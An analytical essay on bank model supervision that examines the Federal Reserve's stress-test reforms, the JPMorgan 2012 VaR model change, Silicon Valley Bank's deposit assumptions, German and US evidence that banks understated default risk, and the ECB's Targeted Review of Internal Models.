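The Federal Reserve also proposed to keep part of the test secret until banks could no longer prepare for it. It would test balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December. Because it would publish the scenarios after that date, banks could not rearrange their loans in response, but the data would be three months older. For banks with large trading operations, the test includes a sudden market shock applied to what they held on one day. The Federal Reserve would pick that day from a full year instead of a five-month window, which would make it harder for a bank to look safe just for the test.

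The final rules largely follow the proposal, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese-language news report from October 2026. The trading banks will face two market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will count whichever causes the larger loss.

These measures deal with last-minute preparation but do much less about slow preparation, because the equations are public all year and a bank can gradually move into businesses where the models predict small losses. By Lazear's reasoning, a fully announced test is a poor fit for banks this large, since they have plenty of staff to study the equations. But the comparison with speeding is imperfect, because regulators have a reason to make the test predictable that police don't have with fines. The test also sets a requirement that banks have to plan around, and they may lend more if they can predict it.

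Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against. He had already dissented on related decisions in February, when he wrote in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that taking public comment on the models would "cause the tests to stagnate". He pointed out that the Board was already leaving banks' requirements at outdated levels instead of using the 2026 results. That is some evidence for his view, but it covers only one year, in which the system was changing. His view will be easier to judge after a few more cycles, when outsiders can see whether the Federal Reserve has added new kinds of risk to the models. The large banks all passed in 2026, as 鲍 notes, which could mean that they are strong or that the test is easy.

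### Checking the controls instead of the activity

In the economists' models, supervisors look at documents because documents are easier to measure. Michael Power gives a more historical explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and Power traces this to political demands for accountability. Auditors could not inspect all this work directly, so they increasingly checked the systems that organisations used to control themselves.

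Bank examinations of models work similarly. A loan model may make thousands of decisions a month. Validators check the model, internal auditors check whether the validators followed the bank's policy, and the examiner reads the auditors' report. Each check costs less than the one before and is further from the loans themselves.

Examining controls is sensible because an examiner who tests a model on 200 altered applications learns how it performs that day, while a bank with good validators will also catch problems that arise next year, after the examiner has left. But to know that the validators are good, the examiner has to compare their work with the model's performance at least occasionally.

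Power also argues that auditing changes the organisations it covers. They have to put their performance into a form that an auditor can check, and this formal version can start to displace the original purpose. A case study of Power's work, written for the UK's national assessment of university research (the REF), gives value-for-money auditing as an example. Auditors promised to look at outcomes and at whether policies worked, but tended to concentrate on measurable outputs and costs.

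The worked example assumes that the bank's own interest in robustness, *m*, stays the same whatever the examiner asks. If staff gradually come to see a complete file as the whole of model safety, *m* will fall, and checklists would be more dangerous than the example suggests. In the favourable case, records make testing easier and the examiner's reward rises from 1 to 2. Robustness work then rises from 2 to 2.67 if *m* stays at 1, but remains at 2 if *m* falls to 0.5. *m* could also rise, since staff may learn from a checklist about a kind of test they had never considered.

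Scholars dispute how far Power's account holds in general. Maijoor (2000), in *The Internal Control Explosion*, agrees that the rise of internal control systems was the most important development to accompany the growth of auditing. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, rejects Power's larger claim that an audit society exists, but acknowledges that his terms have become extraordinarily popular. Power's book interprets a broad trend across many fields, but it doesn't measure how much real work audits displaced in any one of them.

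### The case for checklists

Without a checklist, two examiners may ask about different things. One might spend the visit on how the loan model treats the self-employed and the other on who signed the validation report. If both use the same list, their agency can compare banks with each other and with their own past results. The Federal Reserve's stress test models similarly leave out certain features of individual banks, giving up some accuracy to make the results consistent and comparable. The risk of a shared list is that every bank ends up with the same gaps. Letting examiners choose from the list, as the OCC did, reduces that risk but makes examinations less consistent.

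Checklists are also most useful where standards are lowest. Documentation can crowd out testing only if the bank would otherwise have done some. If a bank has no interest in robustness, so that *m* is zero, a checklist displaces no testing and at least leaves the bank with a list of its models and someone responsible for each. Checklists also help inexperienced examiners. Someone with no statistical training can notice that a model is missing from the inventory, which may be the first sign that nobody has been checking it.

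Some records are necessary for any later test. An examiner who wants to repeat a bank's calculation needs the version of the model the bank used, the data it ran on and the assumptions behind it. If a model fails after five years, investigators need the same things to find out why. This is the strongest reason to think γ is sometimes negative, but it applies only to records like these. An agency could therefore shorten its questionnaire by keeping the entries that would help someone rerun a test and removing those that only show that a meeting took place.

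Written questions also protect banks from arbitrary judgment. An experienced examiner who isn't limited to a list may find weaknesses the list would miss, but a careless or hostile one may mark a bank down over a matter of taste. The bank will struggle to prove this because the report is confidential and appeals are rare. A published question gives the bank a standard to cite. The banks that sued over the stress test wanted this kind of protection, and the Federal Reserve cites a successful appeal by Goldman Sachs as an example of useful feedback on one of its models.

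Like a checklist, a test that the bank can repeat provides this protection. If an examiner changes the income figures in 200 loan applications and the model's decisions change drastically, the bank can ask for the applications and run them again. It can then argue that the altered figures were unrealistic or that the examiner made a mistake. The bank has much less evidence for challenging an examiner's judgment that its validation policy lacks sufficient detail.

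## JPMorgan in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Two cases offer a rare look inside confidential bank examinations. After JPMorgan Chase lost billions of dollars on credit derivatives in 2012, a Senate subcommittee obtained the bank's emails and many of its regulator's records. After Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published letters its supervisors had sent the bank. At both banks, a model showed that the bank had exceeded one of its own risk limits, and the bank responded by changing the model.

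Supervisors might miss a problem like this because they ask the wrong question, or because they accept a document as the answer to the right one. They might also know about the problem and fail to act. These failures need different remedies. A better questionnaire helps only examiners who ask the wrong question. Examiners who accept paperwork need to see tests, and those who know about the problem but don't act need more authority or more willingness to use it.

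### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Through its Synthetic Credit Portfolio, the office traded credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described the portfolio as protection against losses on its loans. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

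The office tracked its risk partly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a chosen level of confidence. JPMorgan used a one-day period and 95% confidence. A VaR of $100 million therefore meant that the bank expected to lose less than $100 million on 95 trading days out of 100, but it did not measure how large the losses might be on the other five.

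In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over a firmwide limit of $125 million. Managers asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, to approve a temporary increase to $140 million. They explained by email that a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million, and Dimon approved the request. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a presentation to investors, also describes the limit as raised in anticipation of the lower VaR.

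The new model took effect at the end of January, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, even though the traders tripled the portfolio over the quarter.

JPMorgan Chase had reasonable grounds for adopting a new model, since staff believed the old one overstated the risk and banks had to prepare for new international capital rules. But the bank acknowledged serious errors in the new model in its Management Task Force report. It released the report in January 2013, the same week it entered into consent orders with the OCC and the Federal Reserve.

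One error was in a spreadsheet formula. The model used the relative change in hazard rates, which are estimates of how likely a company is to default in a given period. The developer meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. If a hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, dividing the change of 0.2 by the average, 2.1, gives a rise of 9.5%, while dividing by the sum, 4.2, gives 4.8%. The result is always half what it should be, because the sum of two numbers is twice their average. The model therefore underestimated the market's volatility. The mistake also affected its estimates of correlation, meaning how closely different positions move together.

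The task force did not attribute the whole fall in VaR to this formula, even though VaR also fell by half. It could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument, and the mistake in the correlations probably offset some of the effect. Infrequent trading also lowered VaR, because the recorded price of some derivatives stayed the same for days and the model treated this as a lack of volatility.

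### What the bank's reviewers approved

JPMorgan had the control that the 2011 guidance called for. A Model Review Group, separate from the trading desk, had to approve the model before the office could use it. JPMorgan described the group as independent in its 2012 presentation.

According to the task force, the group noted in its approval documents that staff calculated VaR by hand, copying figures from one spreadsheet to another, and that this process was "error prone". It approved the model anyway, on condition that the office automate the calculation at about the same time. The reviewers had no good reason to think the office could do this so quickly. Neither they nor the office's risk managers followed up, and the office never finished the work.

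The reviewers also did little back-testing, because the office lacked the data on past positions for a fuller test. They didn't compare the two models' results either, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and so its figures would be more accurate. Skipping this comparison was probably their worst mistake. Running both models on the same positions would have shown the VaR halving, and someone would have had to explain which changes in the method caused it.

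Independence was weaker at lower levels. The person who built the model had never developed a VaR model before, and the employee who ran it reported to that person. If the employee had found a mistake, they would have had to report it to the boss who made it, at a time when the office badly wanted a lower VaR.

The resulting file was tidy, with a review by a separate group, a written approval, a list of limitations and an action plan. It would have earned a "yes" to most of the questions on the form that the OCC later gave its examiners. But an examiner who read the approval closely would have found the words "error prone", and could have asked in one phone call whether the automation had happened. To find the faulty formula, the examiner would have had to check a result, for example by recalculating one day's VaR from the raw prices.

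### What the OCC saw

The OCC supervised JPMorgan's main bank and had examiners permanently on site. The Senate subcommittee found that the regular risk reports they received from the bank disclosed both the January breach and the expected 44% reduction. The OCC did not ask how a change of model could remove so much risk. From January to April 2012, the bank's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times.

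The OCC had also examined the Chief Investment Office in 2010 and issued a matter requiring attention, which told the bank to formalize its framework for managing the office's investments, including by documenting investment policies and decisions. The head of the office objected strongly, and the OCC did not make sure that the bank complied. A written policy might have forced the bank to state the portfolio's purpose and size, but it might equally have become another document that examiners accepted.

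JPMorgan made the examiners' job harder. The subcommittee found that the bank left important information about the portfolio out of its reports, and that in late January managers told the OCC they planned to shrink the portfolio. The OCC learned from newspaper reports in April how large the positions had become.

By then the losses were mounting. On 10 April alone the portfolio lost about $400 million, six times the new model's January VaR and three times the old model's figure. JPMorgan abandoned the new model in May and raised its published figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

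### Why the controls at JPMorgan failed

VaR was partly the wrong thing to ask about. Even a perfectly coded model would have estimated losses only for an ordinary day in a market where the bank could sell. By March the bank's positions were so large that other traders had noticed them, and it could not close them without moving prices against itself. A more useful question would have been how much the bank could lose if it had to close the portfolio over several months.

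JPMorgan also had a separate model, the comprehensive risk measure, which estimated losses over a year in stressed conditions. In early 2012 it put the portfolio's possible loss at $6.3 billion, which was very close to the eventual loss, though partly by luck. A second model helps only if somebody takes the discrepancy seriously, and the subcommittee found that the office's own risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage".

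JPMorgan's approval of the VaR model is a clear case of paperwork being accepted in place of a result. The bank's own reviewers asked whether the calculation was reliable, found that it was not, and accepted a plan to fix it. The published record does not show that OCC examiners read the approval in January and were satisfied by it. They seem to have relied on the bank having a process for reviewing models.

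The examiners knew about the breach and the new model, which was enough to justify a question. But the bank had hidden from them how fast the portfolio was growing, so it would be unfair to say that they understood the danger and ignored it. Their failure was closer to a lack of curiosity about a number that had moved in the direction the bank wanted.

JPMorgan Chase conceded in its 2012 presentation that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio. The consent orders that followed required better controls over models, among other things. This does not establish how much the VaR model contributed to the loss. The traders might have built the same positions under the old model, but they would have had to request a much higher limit, and such requests tend to attract attention.

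### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

SVB's risk was simpler. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, who deposited large sums when interest rates were low. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds at low fixed rates. The bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, and customers could withdraw their deposits at any time. Most of the deposits were above the federal insurance limit of $250,000, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank.

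A bank can measure this exposure in two main ways. It can project its net interest income, the interest it earns minus the interest it pays, usually over the next year or two, to see the effect on short-run profits. It can also estimate its economic value of equity, which is what, if rates changed, its assets would be worth minus what its deposits and other debts would be worth. This second measure captures long-run losses that have yet to reach the accounts.

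The equity measure depends heavily on duration. For a bond, this is roughly the percentage of its value lost when rates rise by one percentage point, so a bond with a duration of five loses about 5%. Deposits have a duration too, though a bank has to estimate it. If customers will leave their money for years at a low rate, the deposits become a cheaper source of funds as market rates rise, and this offsets some of the loss on the bonds. For assets *A* and deposits *L*, with durations *D*ₐ and *D*ₗ, the loss of equity value from a rate rise of *x* is approximately:

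*x* × (*D*ₐ*A* − *D*ₗ*L*)

A hypothetical bank holds $100 billion of bonds, funded by $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. The bonds have a duration of five, and the bank's limit is a 20% loss of equity value. Rates rise by one percentage point.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Offset from deposits | Loss of equity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 32%, over the limit |
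| 4 years | $5.0 billion | $3.6 billion | 14%, within the limit |
| 0 (customers leave at once) | $5.0 billion | $0 | 50%, over the limit |

The bank in the second row owns the same bonds as the bank in the first. Only its opinion of its customers has changed.

SVB did much the same in April 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, the bank had breached its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. It dealt with the latest breach by making "counterintuitive modeling assumptions" about how long deposits would stay. The assumptions were counterintuitive because rising rates give customers a reason to move their money, which should shorten the duration of deposits. SVB also removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

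The bank supported the change with a consultant's deposit study and its own staff's analysis, but the full review concludes that together these did not justify the new assumption. Much of the deposit base was so new that there was little history to study. An examiner who asked whether the bank had evidence for its assumption could have been given a professional report, but asking to see the model rerun with the old assumption would have revealed the breach. By late 2022, examiners could also have checked the assumption directly against the bank's deposit balances, because customers were steadily withdrawing money.

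By the end of 2022, SVB's unrealized losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other securities at a loss and would seek new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

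The interest-rate model was only part of the reason Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also blames the bank's concentrated customer base, its concentration of uninsured deposits, and managers who pursued growth without adequate controls. A bank with the same bonds might have survived if its depositors had been slower to withdraw their money.

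### The 31 open findings

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Only one was directly about interest-rate risk. Supervisors had issued six on liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it) and three on the board, risk management and internal audit. Others concerned subjects less related to the failure, such as information technology.

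The Federal Reserve (2023) published its review of the failure on 28 April 2023. It covers both the rules that applied to SVB and how supervisors applied them, from 2017 to the day before the run. The main events look like this:

| Date | What SVB did | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Breached its interest-rate limits on and off | Rated management satisfactory and liquidity strong |
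| 2020–2022 | Bought long-term bonds, then removed hedges | Identified interest-rate weaknesses in three successive examinations, without a finding |
| Late 2021 | Kept growing | Issued six findings on liquidity |
| April 2022 | Assumed that deposits would stay longer | Issued no finding on the change |
| May 2022 | – | Issued three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Began failing its internal liquidity stress tests | Lowered the management rating |
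| November 2022 | – | Issued the first finding on interest-rate risk |
| March 2023 | Failed | Had not finished downgrading the rating for interest-rate risk |

In November 2022, examiners told the bank that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable. This was a good finding because it addressed what the model produced rather than who had approved it. But by then the Federal Reserve had raised its policy rate from near zero to almost 4%, and most of the losses on the bank's bonds had already occurred.

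The timing shows that a wrong question is only part of the explanation. Supervisors did ask about interest-rate risk, and the bank's equity measure had provided useful information about it for years. The bank's board was less well informed, because the Federal Reserve found that its chosen measures provided "limited visibility" into the bank's vulnerabilities. Management concentrated on short-run profit and the danger of rates falling. Supervisors also asked too little about liquidity while SVB was growing, because they were still using limited reviews meant for smaller banks.

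There is less evidence that a document satisfied the supervisors. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review says that for both liquidity and interest rates, SVB changed its assumptions to reduce the measured risk "rather than fully addressing the underlying risks". But the review does not show that examiners studied the new deposit assumption in April 2022 and accepted it. They issued a finding on the simulations seven months later, so the consultant's study at most gave the bank some extra time.

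The best explanation is that supervisors saw the weakness and didn't act. They recorded it in 2020, when Silicon Valley Bank could still have bought shorter bonds or kept its hedges. They may not have grasped how serious it was, as the Federal Reserve says. But they noted it in three examinations in a row, so it is hard to argue that no one had thought to look for it.

### Slow and deferential, or distracted by process?

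The Federal Reserve says its supervisors were too slow and too deferential. It calls their approach "too deliberative", with staff who kept gathering evidence and looking for consensus. The ratings SVB had earned as a smaller bank led the new team, assigned in 2021, to assume that it was well managed. The Federal Reserve also blames policy changes. After Congress loosened the rules for midsize banks in 2018, the Board reduced its requirements for banks like SVB, and supervisors came under pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to meet a higher burden of proof. Some became reluctant to escalate problems.

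This last part is the weakest, because the evidence for a change in attitude is mostly what staff remember, whereas a change in rules leaves a record. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the conclusions about the supervisory stance the most interesting in the review and the most nebulous. Michael Barr, who led the review as vice chair for supervision, also had a stake in the conclusions. He took office in July 2022 and favored tougher rules, and the review traces much of the problem to policies adopted before he arrived. But the review also criticizes supervisors who worked under him, and blaming only the bank would have been easier.

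American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* accepts that both management and supervisors failed, but disputes that the 2018 reform was to blame, pointing instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's rapid interest-rate increases. Those increases did cause the losses on the bonds, but they do little to excuse the supervisors, because every bank faced the same rates and an interest-rate model is meant to show what happens when rates rise.

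The Bank Policy Institute offered a competing interpretation in May 2023, after reviewing the examination reports that the Federal Reserve had released. It argued that examiners spent their time on governance and process while the bank accumulated an obvious financial risk. Although the institute lobbies for large banks, which would benefit from fewer findings, the list of findings gives its argument some support. A bank with 31 problems to correct can't easily tell that one of them could destroy it within months, and time that staff spend answering findings about information technology is not available for hedging bonds.

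The three examinations are again a difficulty for this reading, because supervisors found the interest-rate problem, which they would have missed if process had distracted them. Some of the process findings were also relevant. The board did not get adequate information about the bank's risks, and supervisors criticised the board's oversight ten months before the failure. People who regard weak governance as an early sign of financial trouble can reasonably cite SVB, but their case is weaker because supervisors rated its management satisfactory until 2021 despite repeatedly noting weak risk management.

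The two readings overlap more than their supporters suggest, because supervisors who must build a thick file before they act will be slow and will also spend much of their time on process. In this case, the examiners had to produce documents as well as the bank. They were still collecting evidence of a risk that had appeared in the bank's own model since 2017, although they could have confirmed it by comparing the value of the bank's bonds with its equity.

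The readings lead to different remedies. Supervisors need backing to issue findings earlier and enforce them if they were too timid, but a shorter list if they were distracted, which is the approach US agencies have since taken. A shorter list would have made the interest-rate finding more prominent, but supervisors issued it only in November 2022, and there is little reason to think they would have issued it two years earlier if they had had fewer other findings. Based on the three examinations, timidity explains more of the delay, while distraction may explain why the bank's managers did not treat the finding as urgent.

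## Banks' capital models and the European Central Bank's review

The JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank cases are well documented because the losses were large, but two cases are not enough to tell whether supervisors generally approve models that understate risk. Testing that requires records of many loans at many banks, showing each bank's estimate of the risk and whether the borrower repaid. Economists have used such records in Germany, and US loan data provide a related test. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has also sent inspectors to check banks' models.

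### How a default estimate sets capital

Regulators give each loan a risk weight, and the bank needs capital equal to at least 8% of the loan multiplied by that weight. Under Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, an ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%. A bank therefore needed €8 million of capital to lend a company €100 million, whether the company was financially sound or close to bankruptcy. This gave banks a reason to prefer risky borrowers, who paid more interest but required no more capital.

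Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the borrower's probability of default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. The table applies figures from *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) to a €100 million loan without collateral to show what the estimate is worth to a bank.

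| Approach | Estimated probability of default | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not used | 100% | €8.0 million |
| Model-based | 0.54% | 76% | €6.1 million |
| Model-based | 0.38% | 65% | €5.2 million |
| Model-based | 0.06% | About 24% | €1.9 million |

Lowering the estimate from 0.54% to 0.38% doesn't change the borrower's risk, but it saves the bank about €0.9 million of capital, enough to support another €17 million of similar lending. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in their estimates saves the most capital.

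On paper, the rules for German banks' capital models were much stricter than a questionnaire. Before a model could lower a bank's capital requirement, the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years, and supervisors had to examine the model. Afterwards the bank had to validate it every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults.

### What German borrowers did

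Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the model-based approach. They were mostly the largest banks, because the approach was expensive to set up.

The 45 banks moved their loans to the new model-based approach in stages, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, each bank could therefore have some loans under that approach and others under the standard one. Banks reported a default estimate for loans in both groups, but the estimate affected capital only for the model-based loans. The researchers compared the two groups from 2008 to 2012, using about 238,000 yearly records of model-based loans and 59,000 of standard ones.

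| Average, 2008–2012 | Model-based loans | Standard loans |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Borrowers that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

This is outcomes analysis on a national scale. The estimates were too low on average where they determined the capital requirement, and slightly too high where they did not. The model-based estimates were below actual defaults in all five years, including the recovery after 2009, so the financial crisis alone does not explain the gap.

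The two groups might still have contained different kinds of company, so the researchers looked at companies that borrowed in the same year from two of the 45 banks, one that had moved its loan to the model-based approach and one that had not. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because the estimate concerns the company and not the terms of the loan. The estimates under the model-based approach were 22% to 29% lower.

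The approved models ranked borrowers from safe to risky slightly better than the others did, but the level of their estimates was wrong. A validator who tested only the ranking would have been right to pass them.

Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of these loans. The figure is rough. About €24 billion of the extra capital came from the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, where banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default and 0.53% did.

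Random errors in honest estimates would produce some of that last gap, because sorting loans by their estimates puts loans whose risk was underestimated by chance in the lowest group. But loans whose risk was overestimated by chance should then be in the highest group, and defaults exceeded the estimates there too, by a factor of 1.2.

### Whether the banks knew

Behn and colleagues think the banks "optimized" the rules, using the discretion that the models gave them to reduce their capital requirements, but don't accuse them of fraud. Their best evidence of a motive is that banks with less capital to spare reported lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year. So did banks that depended more on lending for income. The larger of the 45 banks understated risk less, which fits this explanation less neatly.

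The interest rates suggest that banks recognised the risk. Banks charged more for the model-based loans, even when lending to the same company in the same year, while telling the supervisor that those loans were safer. This evidence is thinner because the register does not record interest rates. The researchers worked them out from repayment patterns and company accounts, which they could do for fewer than 12,000 of the yearly records. A bank may also charge more for reasons unrelated to default.

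When a loan moved to the model-based approach, its estimate did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have lowered the estimates on their existing loans. Among model-based loans, the gap between estimates and defaults was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loan officers may have stopped giving the models bad news that was hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers.

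Banks could also underestimate the risk of their loans without misreporting anything. If several banks compete for a company's business, the one whose model produces the lowest risk estimate may be the most likely to win it, and that bank then accumulates loans whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but a bank that underestimated risk should have offered lower interest rates, and these banks charged higher ones.

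Either explanation should worry a supervisor who relies on an approved model. In the multitask model described earlier, a bank neglects testing because the examiner rewards documents. Here the supervisor rewarded the bank's own low estimates of risk, and those estimates became less accurate. Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to those as well.

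The pattern is easier to see in a national register than at one bank. Suppose a bank has 200 borrowers with an estimated default probability of 0.06% and a true one of 0.53%. If defaults are independent, the bank will see no defaults in about one year out of three, and usually only one or two in the other years. An examiner could easily attribute those few defaults to bad luck. German supervisors also had hundreds of models to check, one at a time, and did not see the interest rates on individual loans. Asking for those rates would have been an easy way to find the estimates that most needed checking.

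### US banks that rated the same borrowers

In the United States, large companies often borrow from a group of banks that share one loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential supervisory data on such loans from 2010 to 2013, covering 7,569 borrowers and 15 very large banks that they could not name. For each loan and quarter, they compared a bank's default estimate with the median estimate of the reporting banks in the group.

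The differences were large and persistent. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with low estimates also tended to have low Tier 1 ratios, meaning little core capital relative to their risk-weighted assets, so the differences may not simply reflect how cautious each bank was. A ratio one percentage point lower was associated with default estimates about 0.07 points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with low and high capital was as much as one percentage point.

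In one example, cutting the estimate for a typical loan from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers its risk weight from 90% to 75%, which reduces the required capital by a sixth.

A bank that likes risk might choose to hold little capital and also sincerely believe that its borrowers are safe. Plosser and Santos tested this by following each bank over time, and found that a bank's risk estimates fell relative to its peers' when its own capital ratio fell. The link was stronger for privately held companies, where there is less public information to check the estimates against. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, which suggests that those banks left out information they used when setting those rates.

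Plosser and Santos show that banks' estimates differed in a self-serving direction, but they did not check the estimates against defaults, so they do not show which banks were right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when the estimates did not yet determine their capital. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reaches the same main conclusion.

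*Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, also uses default estimates that banks report to the Federal Reserve. It traces disagreement between banks partly to differences in their credit models and access to private information, so not all of the disagreement is self-serving.

The German and US studies conflict over which borrowers' risk was understated most. In Germany it was the safest borrowers, and Behn and colleagues explain that small changes to their estimates save the most capital. In the US data, the link with low capital was strongest for the riskiest borrowers, and Plosser and Santos explain that their estimates have to change more to save the same amount. Both explanations rely on the same formula, and because it can account for opposite results, it is weak evidence for a motive. Part of the conflict may come from measurement, since the US study uses percentage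 points, which are naturally larger for risky borrowers. The link between low capital and low risk estimates appears in both countries and is much better supported.

### The Targeted Review of Internal Models

The ECB started its own check in 2016 because it was concerned that banks' models gave different capital requirements for similar risks. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. They inspected the models for market risk and for the risk that a trading partner defaults, except for a few specialised ones. There were too many credit models to inspect them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst.

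Every team used the same data requests and inspection tools. Experts from the ECB and from a national authority that had not taken part then checked each draft report, so that similar faults would lead to similar findings.

The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 findings and rated about 30% of them as severe. Most findings on credit models concerned either the probability of default or the loss given default, the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults.

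| Type of model | Investigations | Severe findings |
|---|---|---|
| Credit: consumers and smaller companies | 85 | On default estimates in 67% of investigations, and on loss estimates in 95% of those that reviewed them |
| Credit: larger companies, financial institutions and specialised lending | 76 | On default or loss estimates in 96% |
| Market risk | 31 | On the method for value at risk in about 60% |
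| Default of trading partners | 8 | On validation or governance in about 60% |

Some of the errors were simple. A bank is supposed to calculate the default rate for each year and then average those rates. In several investigations, inspectors found that the bank had instead divided its total defaults across all years by its total borrowers. In the ECB's hypothetical example, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The correct average is 3.1%, but the shortcut gives 2.7% because it gives more weight to the recent years, which have more borrowers and lower default rates. Other banks included customers who had no loan or credit line, which also tended to lower the default rate.

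The ECB concluded that banks could generally keep using their models, but 74% of the 253 decisions it issued or was preparing contained at least one limitation. A limitation restricts a model or raises its results until the bank fixes the fault. Together with the model changes approved during the review, these limitations were expected to add about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models. At the basic 8% requirement, that increase equals €22 billion of capital.

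### Whether inspection caught errors or produced paperwork

The ECB had good evidence that closer inspection caught real errors, such as wrong averages, which good documentation does not fix. The total effect may also be larger than the estimate, because some banks improved their models before the inspectors arrived, and others withdrew applications or asked to return to simpler methods.

But the ECB acknowledges that some of the inspectors' findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or because guidance had been unclear. In those cases, the supervisor who approved the model may have seen the bank's method and accepted it.

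The rise in banks' risk-weighted assets reflects uncertainty as well as risk that inspectors found. For larger companies, which rarely default, inspectors often could not tell how wrong a bank's loss estimates were. In those cases the ECB imposed a minimum based on the regulators' standard values, which is a sensible response to a doubtful estimate. The ECB's press release (2021) therefore goes too far in attributing the rise to the discovery that banks held more risk than they had estimated.

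The review produced a good deal of paperwork. The ECB could order a bank to make a change, to either change or explain its method, or to provide more analysis, justification or documentation. It was more likely to order a change where the rules prescribed a calculation, and it often asked for documentation and justification where banks were free to design their own approach. The most common example was the choice of variables that separate good borrowers from bad ones. An inspector can prove that an average is wrong, but proving that a bank should have used a different variable is much harder.

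The ECB reviewed governance at 55 banks mainly through a questionnaire, the banks' documents and short visits. The review produced 639 recommendations but only 45 findings of an outright breach, and the remedies rarely changed a risk estimate directly. The ECB believes governance contributes less than modelling choices to differences in risk-weighted assets, but says it cannot demonstrate this. The limitations on credit models came from on-site investigations, in which inspectors worked through the banks' data and calculations. Those investigations covered different subjects, so comparing them with the governance review is not a fair test of questionnaires.

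For market risk, the ECB also tied capital requirements directly to its findings. Banks multiply their value at risk by at least three when they calculate the requirement. The ECB added to this multiplier according to the number and severity of the findings that a bank had not yet fixed, and the addition averaged 0.63 across 30 banks. A bank could therefore lower its capital requirement by closing findings, which gave it a strong reason to fix its models but also to argue over what counted as a fix.

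It is less clear whether the review made estimates more accurate. The ECB reports that the spread between banks' average loss estimates for larger companies narrowed considerably in a simulation of its measures. A common minimum would narrow the spread even if it were set at the wrong level. A better test would repeat the German comparison to see whether the inspected models' default estimates now match actual defaults. That would need several more years of data, preferably including a recession.

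Regulators have also reduced the damage a wrong model can do. In 2017 the Basel Committee, the international body behind the capital agreements, completed reforms that prevent a bank's models from lowering its capital requirement below a set fraction of the standard one. Supervisors can apply this limit without working out which banks' estimates are biased.

### The ECB's guide to internal models

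The ECB wrote a guide for the review explaining how it interprets the legal requirements for models. Banks and industry groups sent more than 1,000 comments during the formal consultation. The ECB published a consolidated version in October 2019 and planned to update it as rules and experience changed. Banks know that inspectors will use the guide, even though it is not law. Unlike a US request letter, it gave them a chance to object to the questions in advance.

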